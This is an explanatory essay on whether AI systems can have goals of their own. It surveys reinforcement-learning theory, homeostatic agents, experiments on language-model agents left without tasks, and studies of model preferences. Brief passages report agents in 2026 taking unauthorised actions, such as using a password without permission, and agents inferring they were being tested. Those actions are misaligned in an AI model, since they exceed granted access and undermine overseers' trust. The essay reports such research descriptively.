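People use "motivation" for all of these, but they can occur separately. A chess program changes its plan when its opponent blocks it, so its behaviour is goal-directed, but a programmer chose the goal. A conscript may guard a bridge for the sake of a war he doesn't believe in. A restless person can feel a strong wish for something without knowing what it is.

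Arguments about AI often shift between two meanings of "motivation": goal-directed behaviour and felt wanting. *What Artificial Intelligence May Be Missing* (*Philosophies*, 2026) states that machine-learning systems have no goals, "only loss functions to optimize". It also argues that AI cannot develop goals of its own without consciousness, and concludes that scaling alone may never produce intelligence of the biological kind. But minimising a loss can produce goal-directed behaviour, as it does in game-playing programs. A lack of consciousness is a reason to deny that a system has felt wanting, but the system could still do a job without it, because how well it does the job depends mostly on its goal-directed behaviour.

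Defenders can make the opposite mistake. Ma and Narayanan use a broad definition of motivation that leaves out both caring and the ability to create new goals autonomously. They may well be right that motivation in this sense needs no body. But a critic who says that AI can't want anything is usually talking about what this definition leaves out.

Technical terms add to the confusion. In machine learning, "intrinsic motivation" is a reward that software computes from the learner's own state, such as its surprise. It sounds like the system's own goal, although a programmer wrote the formula. Specialists also disagree on what to call bodily needs, and even two papers that share an author, Yoshida, use opposite terms. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) calls the need to keep the body in balance an intrinsic motivation of all living creatures, while *Emergence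 of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) calls it extrinsic.

### Is predicting the next word a goal?

Sutton argued that next-word prediction gives a system no goal in the world, because the prediction does not influence the words that arrive. His objection casts doubt even on whether such a system's behaviour is goal-directed. Similarly, a weather forecaster can be right about the rain every day without causing it or preferring it to sunshine.

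This describes pretraining well, because the text is fixed. Training increases

Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and xₜ is the token that actually comes next. Suppose 60% of the people who write about a puzzle give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one. The best possible predictor then gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6.

Reinforcement learning on tasks has a different objective. If R(y) is the reward for an answer *y*, training increases the average reward,

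Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y).

If only the right answer earns a reward, training pushes its probability from 0.1 towards 1, no matter how many people got the puzzle wrong. An agent's output also affects what it receives next, unlike a prediction about a fixed text. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that such an agent still works by predicting likely text, but after enough reinforcement learning, "likely" no longer means likely in human writing. Some of the resulting goals involve only symbols, such as writing a proof that passes a proof checker, while others involve the world, such as repairing an online shop so that customers can pay. Sutton's objection therefore applies only to pure prediction.

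In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Sutton, Silver, Singh and Precup proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food has to find nuts, remember where it buried them and keep rivals away. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to see, handle delicate objects and anticipate what people will do. The hypothesis leaves open how long the learning would take. Evolution needed billions of years, so learning from a reward might work in principle but be too slow for engineers to use.

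Ma and Narayanan broadly agree, but add that the reward must be tied to something of real use in the world. Survival, they argue, is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", and it required intelligence only because it was so difficult. An equally demanding goal in a rich digital environment could have the same effect. For example, an agent that had to earn a certain sum by a deadline could sell code fixes and small programs, work out which paid best, and concentrate on those.

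Agents that write and test software show that goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a living body. But Ma and Narayanan assume in a footnote that computing power and energy are practically free, so their agent never has to work to keep itself running. For them this is a simplification, but critics who connect motivation with survival would say it removes the agent's only chance of having a goal of its own.

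### The argument from mortality

The strongest case for a principled limit goes as follows:

1. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has something to lose.
2. An organism always has something to lose, because it must keep rebuilding itself or cease to exist.
3. Software doesn't have to do anything to go on existing.
4. So nothing is good or bad for software, and its goals are really those of the people who built it.

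The idea that an organism rebuilds itself comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living systems autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the proteins that build its membrane, and the membrane holds the proteins together so that they can keep working. If this process stops, the cell soon breaks down. The *Philosophies* article contrasts a horse, which grows and heals, with a motorcycle, which is faster but needs a factory to build it and people to maintain it.

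Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the argument to robots in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They argued that giving a machine a body with sensors and motors isn't enough, because the designer still decides what counts as success. In their view, a machine would have to produce and maintain itself as a distinct system and regulate its interactions with the world to stay viable, which most robots, like chatbots, don't do.

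The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects the feeling of wanting with survival. He thinks that feelings reflect how well the body is regulating itself, and that people need them to make sensible decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient with damage to the front of the brain who spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested one, the patient accepted it at once. Such cases are evidence that people rely on feelings to decide, but a scheduling program can choose between two dates without them. And even if feelings do reflect how well a body is regulating itself, we don't know whether regulating a simulated body would produce them. The *Philosophies* article also leaves open the possibility of machine consciousness, and whether any digital computer could be conscious is a wider question than motivation.

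### Does anything matter only to mortals?

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns. The flame can go out at any moment, yet nobody thinks this matters to it. So being at risk isn't enough to make things matter to whatever is at risk. Supporters of the argument can answer that a flame, unlike even a bacterium, does nothing to protect itself when conditions change.

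Being at risk may not be necessary either. Suppose doctors could restore anyone who died from a perfect backup. People would have much less to fear, but they would still hate toothache and look forward to dinner. A supporter of the argument might reply that we have such feelings only because our ancestors could die. That may explain how wanting evolved, but it doesn't show that being at risk is part of what wanting is, which the argument requires.

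Mortal people also want many things that do nothing for their survival. In a peer review published by eLife, a reviewer of research on homeostasis (the regulation that keeps body temperature and other variables within a safe range) objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin suggest in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) that the body has to estimate from taste what a food will do for it, and that a very tasty food can make it overestimate. This would explain how a mechanism for staying healthy can lead people to overeat, but it also means that what people want can differ from what keeps them alive.

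Self-production is also a matter of degree. The *Philosophies* article claims that AI depends on outside supplies and guidance, whereas life replicates, grows and adapts on its own. But a foal needs a mother, and a horse needs grass and gut bacteria. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine to do the work of her kidneys, but her wishes are still her own. Those who think motivation requires self-production have to say how much of it is needed.

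The claim about software is the most secure part of the argument, because a model can sit unused on a disk for years and still work afterwards. But this reflects how people build and store AI systems today. The *Philosophies* article says that its distinction would need rethinking if machines came to produce and maintain themselves, and that nobody knows whether they could. So even if the rest of the argument is right, it sets a principled limit only for systems that others build and maintain.

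### Evolution chose human drives

The conclusion that an AI system's goals belong to its designers also raises a problem about human goals. People don't choose to get thirsty or to like sugar, because evolution gave them these drives. If goals that come from outside a system can't be its own, then people have hardly any goals of their own.

Critics can reply that evolution, unlike a company, had no purpose, and that thirst benefits the person who drinks while the autocomplete's reward benefits Cursor. Who benefits is a better test of whose goal it is, but it excludes some animals. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver to breed and then die. The drive to breed does the salmon no good, but it still seems to be the salmon's own.

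Perhaps a goal is our own if we can examine it and give it up, as people do when they stop smoking. That would be a demanding test for AI, but passing it wouldn't obviously require a metabolism. Researchers can look for relevant evidence in what agents do when nobody gives them a task.

The comparison with evolution also shows that what drives people can differ from what they were selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Similarly, developers choose what to reward during training, but the trained model may pursue other goals.

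Whether AI systems can have goals of their own therefore depends partly on what "own" means. If a system's own goals must serve its self-maintenance, software that others maintain can't have any. But by that definition, breeding doesn't seem to be a salmon's own goal either, since it doesn't help the salmon maintain itself. Other definitions leave the question open.

### Rewards for curiosity

Engineers can also reduce how much designers have to specify. One way is to reward an agent for surprise. The agent predicts what its sensors will register next, ŝₜ₊₁, compares this with what they do register, sₜ₊₁, and receives the error as its reward:

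rₜ = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖².

A familiar corridor soon earns nothing, so the agent moves on. But it may get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which it can never learn to predict. A common remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the average error *e* in an activity has fallen over the last *k* steps:

rₜ = eₜ₋ₖ − eₜ.

With made-up numbers, the two rewards compare as follows:

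| Where the agent is | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In front of static | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| New maze | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

An agent that receives the progress reward would choose the maze and leave once it had nothing more to learn there. It might open a door to find something new, although nobody told it to open doors. Its designer still decides that it should learn, but no longer has to choose each goal.

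Curiosity alone won't keep an agent charged or undamaged. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, regard curiosity and bodily needs as complementary. For instance, an agent that has found water should return to it when thirsty, but it also has to explore to find food.

### Rewards for staying in balance

Keramati and Gutkin's method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, computes rewards from the state of the body. The body has several variables hᵢ, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has an ideal value, or set point, hᵢ*. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from its set points:

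D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where *n* and *m* are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. The reward is the fall in drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Take temperature alone, with a set point of 37 and both constants equal to 1. Moving from 35 to 36 earns

|37 − 35| − |37 − 36| = 2 − 1 = 1.

Warming from 37 to 38 gives a reward of −1, so the same heater can be good or bad depending on the state of the body. With *n* = 2, warming from 35 to 36 gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, but warming from 36 to 37 gives only 1. This fits the observation that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

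Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Two routes from 35 to 37 show why this condition is needed:

| Route | Rewards | Plain total | Total if the second reward counts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 → 36 → 37 | 1, then 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 35 → 30 → 37 | −5, then 7 | 2 | 1.3 |

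Without the discount, nearly freezing to death on the way would make no difference.

A learner of this kind can also act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same anticipatory response from the homeostatic reward.

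Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin see it as an advantage of this method that the reward comes from inside the agent. But a programmer still has to choose the robot's set points, whereas evolution set them for animals.

### What agents with needs have done

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, built a simulated four-legged animal that had to find red and blue food. Its stores of two nutrients fell constantly, and it "died" if either store went too far above or below the set point. Starting from a balanced state, it would have starved without food in about five and a half minutes of simulated time, and each piece of food extended that time by about 33 seconds. It learned to control its eight joints, walk and look for food.

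The researchers then gave the animals unbalanced food, which forced them to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of the other. Real species make this compromise in different ways. The simulated animals reproduced three of the known patterns when the researchers changed how the animals' bodies processed the nutrients. But even these animals' motivation did not come entirely from their needs, because the reward also included small penalties for tilting the body and for using the motors forcefully, which the researchers had added to make training easier.

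Physical robots have done simpler things. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes Mini, a social robot with simulated hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Over 300 time steps, Mini raised its overall well-being from 50 out of 100 to around 90 and kept it there. It couldn't reach 100 because it could meet only one need at a time while the others got worse. In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot carried out a task while keeping its charge and temperature within limits. The researchers simulated both readings, partly because they might have lost the experimental data if a real battery had run out. Failing to keep the readings within limits would therefore not have harmed the robot.

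Yoshida and Man tested whether an agent with needs would help another. One agent could walk to a food source, and either eat the food or carry it to a partner who couldn't reach any. The trial ended if either agent's energy went out of range. Passing food on did nothing for the first agent's own energy, so they tried adding the partner's drive to its own at half weight:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner.

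The first agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, as people do from a face.

| What the first agent had | Average number of steps both survived |
|---|---|
| Information about the partner's need | 356 |
| A share in the partner's need | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625 to 2,812 |

A partner that started at its set point and got no food would last about 333 steps, so information alone produced almost no help. This supports Ma and Narayanan's view that knowledge doesn't supply a goal until something ranks one outcome above another. The result doesn't show that an agent must have needs of its own in order to help. Yoshida and Man did not test an agent rewarded only for its partner's energy, which might well learn to pass food too.

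### Giving language models an inner state

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues (2025) want to extend these ideas to models that handle images as well as text. They propose "internal embodiment", in which a system continuously tracks its own internal state. The model would have variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and alter what counts as a reward. Researchers could test it by giving it a task and seeing whether it stopped to rest or find "food" when its energy ran low. When the paper was written, nobody had applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to multimodal models.

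Kadambi and colleagues argue that models need internal states like hunger or body temperature for human-level generalisation, but their main example is weak support. People can recognise a human figure from about a dozen dots placed on its joints. Gemini 2.0 mistook one such picture for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the figure when it was upright, but not reliably when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. The newer model improved without such states, and Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and design to overcome these failures.

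They are more convincing when they say that information about the body differs from other information. An animal can survive a wide range of sights and sounds, but its body temperature has to stay within a few degrees. Adding a number called "energy" to a model wouldn't reproduce this unless something depended on the number. A laptop dims its screen when its battery is low, but few people would say that it wants to be charged.

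*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes motivation in an agent without a body. The agent regulates needs such as competence, certainty and good relations with the user. Each need produces an urge whose strength depends on how far the need is from its target. Small gaps may have little effect, while large ones quickly become pressing. If the user says something confusing, the need for certainty might lead the agent to ask a question before answering. The agent tries to satisfy each need to an acceptable level rather than as much as possible, so it shouldn't keep comforting a user who only asked for a train timetable.

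## What do AI agents do when nobody gives them a task?

An agent with simulated hunger looks for food because its designers gave it that need. Some researchers have run ordinary language-model agents without such a need or a task, and recorded what they did. If the agents did nothing, that would support critics who say that AI systems only carry out other people's goals, but if they acted, the researchers would still have to work out where the agents' goals came from.

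### Thirty hours on an island

The most detailed experiment comes from MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a body in a simulated world to Claude Code, a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.7. The world was an island with hills of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent perceived it only through a text list of where everything was. It could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. It also had a folder for notes, with one file for events and another for knowledge and techniques.

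Thirteen agents started from identical conditions, and each spent thirty hours on the island. Every hour, a program put the objects back and cleared the conversation, so only the folder carried over. The first message was just "Begin". Nobody set a task or a score, and nobody intervened during the runs.

The agents found plenty to do. Eight climbed to the top of the Spire, the island's highest point. The fastest got there in its second hour and the slowest in its last hour. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 spelled out Eko, the name its instructions had given it. It also set up cubes as bowling pins and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Agent 12 never climbed anything, but in 25 sessions in a row it drew a different figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. Some agents also rested, replying with only a full stop to each automatic prompt to continue.

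### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with what philosophers and biologists have written about play, and found four of its usual signs:

- The agents made up rules they didn't need. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a monument and hopped all the way round without touching the ground.
- They returned to old activities and changed them. Agent 1 began by throwing and catching one object, and later invented its own forms of juggling.
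- They pretended. Agent 10 laid out twelve cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood where the hour hand should be.
- They seemed to do things for their own sake, and readily changed or dropped their goals.

The main example of the last sign is a juggling record. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, which reported fifty successful rounds in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent found that it had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go, so it cancelled the record and started over with stricter rules.

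Nobody had asked for a record, so the agent gained nothing by being honest. If a goal is our own when we can examine it and give it up, this is limited evidence that the agent's goal was its own. The agent questioned whether it had succeeded at juggling, but not whether juggling was worth doing. Developers also train programming assistants to check their results, so the agent may have been applying a habit from that training. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

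### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and an hour to work on each in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents with empty notes received the same goals.

| Goal | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
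| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

If experience made no difference, a gap of 8 to 2 or more would occur about 4% of the time. The groups are small, but two of the other goals show a gap in the same direction.

Both groups used the same model with the same parameters, so the advantage must have come from the notes. The researchers checked this by erasing one piece of knowledge at a time from the notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more cubes. When they erased every mention of this effect from agent 2's notes, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its results on the other goals didn't change.

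Six agents had also discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The designers hadn't known this, because GPT-5.5 had added the rule on its own when it wrote the island's code. Agent 1 took one minute to land a cube on the Spire with its notes on this technique, and 19 minutes without them.

False notes made some agents perform worse. Agent 7 had written that it couldn't reliably stack cubes by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased this note, it built taller towers. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time trying. Such notes are hard to correct because agents that believe them won't make the attempt that would prove them wrong. Two experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, lower than any new agent's.

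The erasing experiments involved only three agents, which the researchers had selected. No comparison group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks. The results show that agents can learn useful things from activities they choose, but not that they learn more this way than from practising assigned tasks.

### How much came from the instructions?

The agents had no task, but they did have instructions. One file described them as naturally curious agents who got bored easily and loved exploring. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

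To see how much the curiosity text mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so Opus 4.7 doesn't need to be told that it is curious. But these agents still received the automatic replies, and their notes files still included instructions to record techniques and, for each hypothesis, what would confirm or refute it. Those instructions alone might encourage an agent to run experiments.

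The researchers also gave the full instructions to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time working on their files or resting. Each model ran in its own company's software, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the curiosity text was neither necessary for Opus's playfulness nor enough to produce it in the other models, so much of that playfulness probably comes from how Anthropic trained Opus. This doesn't settle whether the goals were the agents' own, just as the fact that evolution gave people their drives doesn't settle whether those drives are their own.

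The play ratings are less reliable than the test results. Claude Opus 5 judged the play and gave Opus 4.7 about five times the total score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic makes all three, and the judge could have favoured a style like its own even though it didn't see the models' names. Counting towers requires no judgement about play. Another problem is that the play totals add up scores from separate episodes, so an agent that did more could score higher without being more playful in any one episode.

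The agents might also have been doing what they thought an experimenter wanted. In early runs, some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment. The researchers then isolated the agents from those folders, but an agent told to do whatever it wants on an empty island may still guess that it is in an experiment.

### Agents with only notes and messages

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to work with. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Their prompt said that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also called them "designed for continuous exploration". Six models had three runs each. A run lasted ten cycles, and in each cycle the model received its earlier messages and wrote a new response. The runs followed three patterns:

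| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent designed a search method based on ant trails, with a repellent scent to mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program, but had no way to run it. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

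Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than self-awareness. The consistency within models fits this, although his low-randomness settings also make repeated runs more alike. Those settings can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This doesn't show that the models lack a drive to preserve themselves, because the runs were short and the agents had few ways to act on one.

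What an agent does also depends on the actions available to it. Opus 4.1 could only write, and it wrote philosophy, while the later Opus 4.7 built and threw things on the island. A weaker model may do little of interest even when its instructions encourage it to do more. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be curious and set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and other standard programming exercises. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again.

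### How people and GPT-4o would pass the time

Unlike these experiments, *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) included people. It asked 176 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine a room containing 25 or 32 objects and invent activities to pass the time there. Some rooms included another person, and others a mannequin. In one condition, GPT-4o also received an individual participant's values and thinking style.

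| Share of suggested activities | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing or household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Activities for several players, when another person was present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o received people's profiles, 74% of its suggestions were mental or artistic activities, such as music and writing. People who valued novelty over tradition suggested activities that others rated as more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not reproduce such patterns.

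Another 75 people rated the suggestions without knowing who had made them. They found GPT-4o's activities more fun, novel and mentally demanding than people's, and less physical. However, they rated all the human suggestions but only the first in each of GPT-4o's sets, which gave GPT-4o an advantage if first ideas tend to be fresher than later ones.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model lacks bodily experience and an inner system of values. They also mention the simpler possibility that companies train chatbots to give engaging answers, which discourages dull suggestions such as resting or cleaning. The island agents spent much of their time climbing, building and throwing, which is a reason to doubt that language models always prefer abstract activities. Lu and colleagues also compared suggestions that neither the people nor GPT-4o had to carry out.

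### Do models have stable preferences?

If a system had motives of its own, we would expect it to prefer some outcomes to others with some consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for this. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models again and again which of two they would prefer. They then looked for a scale that would fit the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

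P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the expression in square brackets equals 1, it chooses *x* 84% of the time.

Such a scale would not fit arbitrary answers well. If each comparison were decided by a coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. These models also picked their top-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

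The scale revealed rankings that a model's answers to direct questions might contradict. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, questioned how fixed such values are. The earlier study had varied the wording and language of its questions, but not the job the model was doing. Trhlik's team had five models make similar choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any such job. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest.

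Some of these changes matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

A student may write an essay defending a view she doesn't hold. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user expected. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one setting doesn't reliably predict what the model will choose in another.

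Other tests also give mixed results:

- Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine models gave stable answers about flights, restaurants and products, but agreed little with one another. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow.
- *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies that depend on the model and on how the question is asked. It suggests giving people the same test, which would show how unusual this is.
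- *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) put eight models through six kinds of trade-off. In 23 of the 48 combinations, a model's choices depended significantly on how intense the scenario was. If the threshold was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce only two or three such results.

Current models therefore seem to have fairly stable broad rankings, while their finer preferences depend on the setting. But a model that ranks outcomes when asked may not act on that ranking, just as most people would rank world peace above a sandwich but still spend their lunch break getting a sandwich.

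### Starting a goal and sticking to it

The island agents started many goals that nobody had assigned them, but their persistence when something got in the way depended partly on outside help. Agent 10, for example, returned to juggling two cubes because its notes listed this as an unsolved challenge, and the automatic replies kept it from stopping altogether.

A language model runs only when another program starts it, but that program can be as simple as a timer. Telling an agent to continue with whatever it wants goes further than a timer, because it instructs the agent to act. Sending the agent only the current time would be a better test of whether it starts anything on its own.

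The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task takes skilled people, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form,

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where *t* is the time people need, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With β = 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long and 33% of the time on tasks twice as long.

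In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success, unlike much ordinary work.

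METR also chooses every task, so a long horizon is not evidence that a model would start a task on its own. Thirty hours on the island is not equivalent to a thirty-hour horizon either, because the agents could switch to something easier whenever they got stuck.

In 2026, agents also took actions that nobody had authorised, some of them during training and safety tests. These actions show persistence more clearly than they show a motive of the agents' own, because they can serve a goal that someone else set. For example, an agent told to repair a website might get in with a password it has no permission to use, but it would still be pursuing the user's goal.

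We would have better evidence that the agent had a motive of its own if it abandoned the repair to do something nobody had asked for, especially if it gave up a reward to do so. Nobody had told the island agents to go bowling, but they had no other work, so they gave up nothing by playing.

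## Is there a proof that no digital computer could match human abilities?

Some critics claim that no digital computer could ever match human abilities, whatever program it runs and however developers train it. Experiments cannot establish this because they show only what particular systems do, so these critics argue from mathematics, biology or the nature of thought.

Two tests help in judging such arguments. The first is whether the argument would also rule out brains producing human abilities. People do everything they do with brains and bodies, which are physical systems, so an argument whose premises are equally true of them must contain a mistake. The second test is whether the argument rules out good performance or only exact reproduction. Two interpreters can both translate a speech well, even though neither could reproduce the other's version word for word.

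The kind of impossibility a critic has in mind also matters. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes five claims about human-level language: no program can produce it, any program would take impossibly long, language models can't learn it from a realistic amount of data, they can't represent what it requires, or it isn't a matter of computation. He finds that surprisingly many arguments are versions of the claim about learning, and that even those he can state precisely are far from proved.

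### Rules for when to apply a rule

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI research in the early 1960s, a few years after the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus criticised programs like Simon's, which stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them.

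Dreyfus argued that rule-based programs could not work out what was relevant. For example, a driver should stop at a red light, unless a police officer waves her through, unless the officer is an actor in a film. A programmer could write a rule for each exception, but those rules would have exceptions too, and the program would need more rules to determine when they applied. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they don't normally act by following rules. A skilled driver sees what the situation calls for, and relies on habits, needs and customs that, in his view, nobody could write down in full.

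The philosopher Jerry Fodor later raised a similar problem about computing time. When something happens, any of a person's beliefs might need to change. Just 50 beliefs, each true or false, allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Guerzhoy notes that the general problem is intractable, but that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. If people rely on good guesses, a computer might too.

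Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, and in 2007 he declared that he had won. But his criticism never covered every digital computer, because a digital computer can run a neural network. The network follows rules too, but they specify how to multiply and add numbers, rather than what to do in a situation such as approaching a red light.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits many generalisations and a network may learn one that no person would. They retold a story, probably a legend, about a network that the army had trained to spot tanks in photographs. It had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. The brothers suggested that a network might generalise as we do only if it had something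 like our bodies, needs and brain structure.

This was a reasonable prediction, but not a proof. Networks still generalise in unexpected ways, as with the transformer that forecast orbits without learning Newton's law. But training on human writing has since given language models a good deal of the shared background that the brothers thought networks would lack. Dreyfus also didn't think that skill was beyond physical systems, since his main evidence was that people have it.

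### The step in Gödel's theorem that people can't take for granted

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Some critics still rely on it. For example, Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites both men for the view that human mathematical insight goes beyond algorithms.

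They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose a formal system F, which consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check, is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did prove G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and so that G is false. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

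Lucas's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program can do all the mathematics I can do. The statements it can prove are those of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a true statement G that the program can't prove.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can do something that the program can't.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning establishes only

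if F is consistent, then G is true,

and F can prove that conditional too. To get from there to G, I have to know that F is consistent, which Gödel showed that F can't prove if it really is consistent. Lucas therefore has to assume not only that human mathematical reasoning is consistent, but that we can know it is.

Experts have been wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. A program that captured everything a mathematician can do would be far more complicated than Frege's few axioms, so she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent, or even that it described her.

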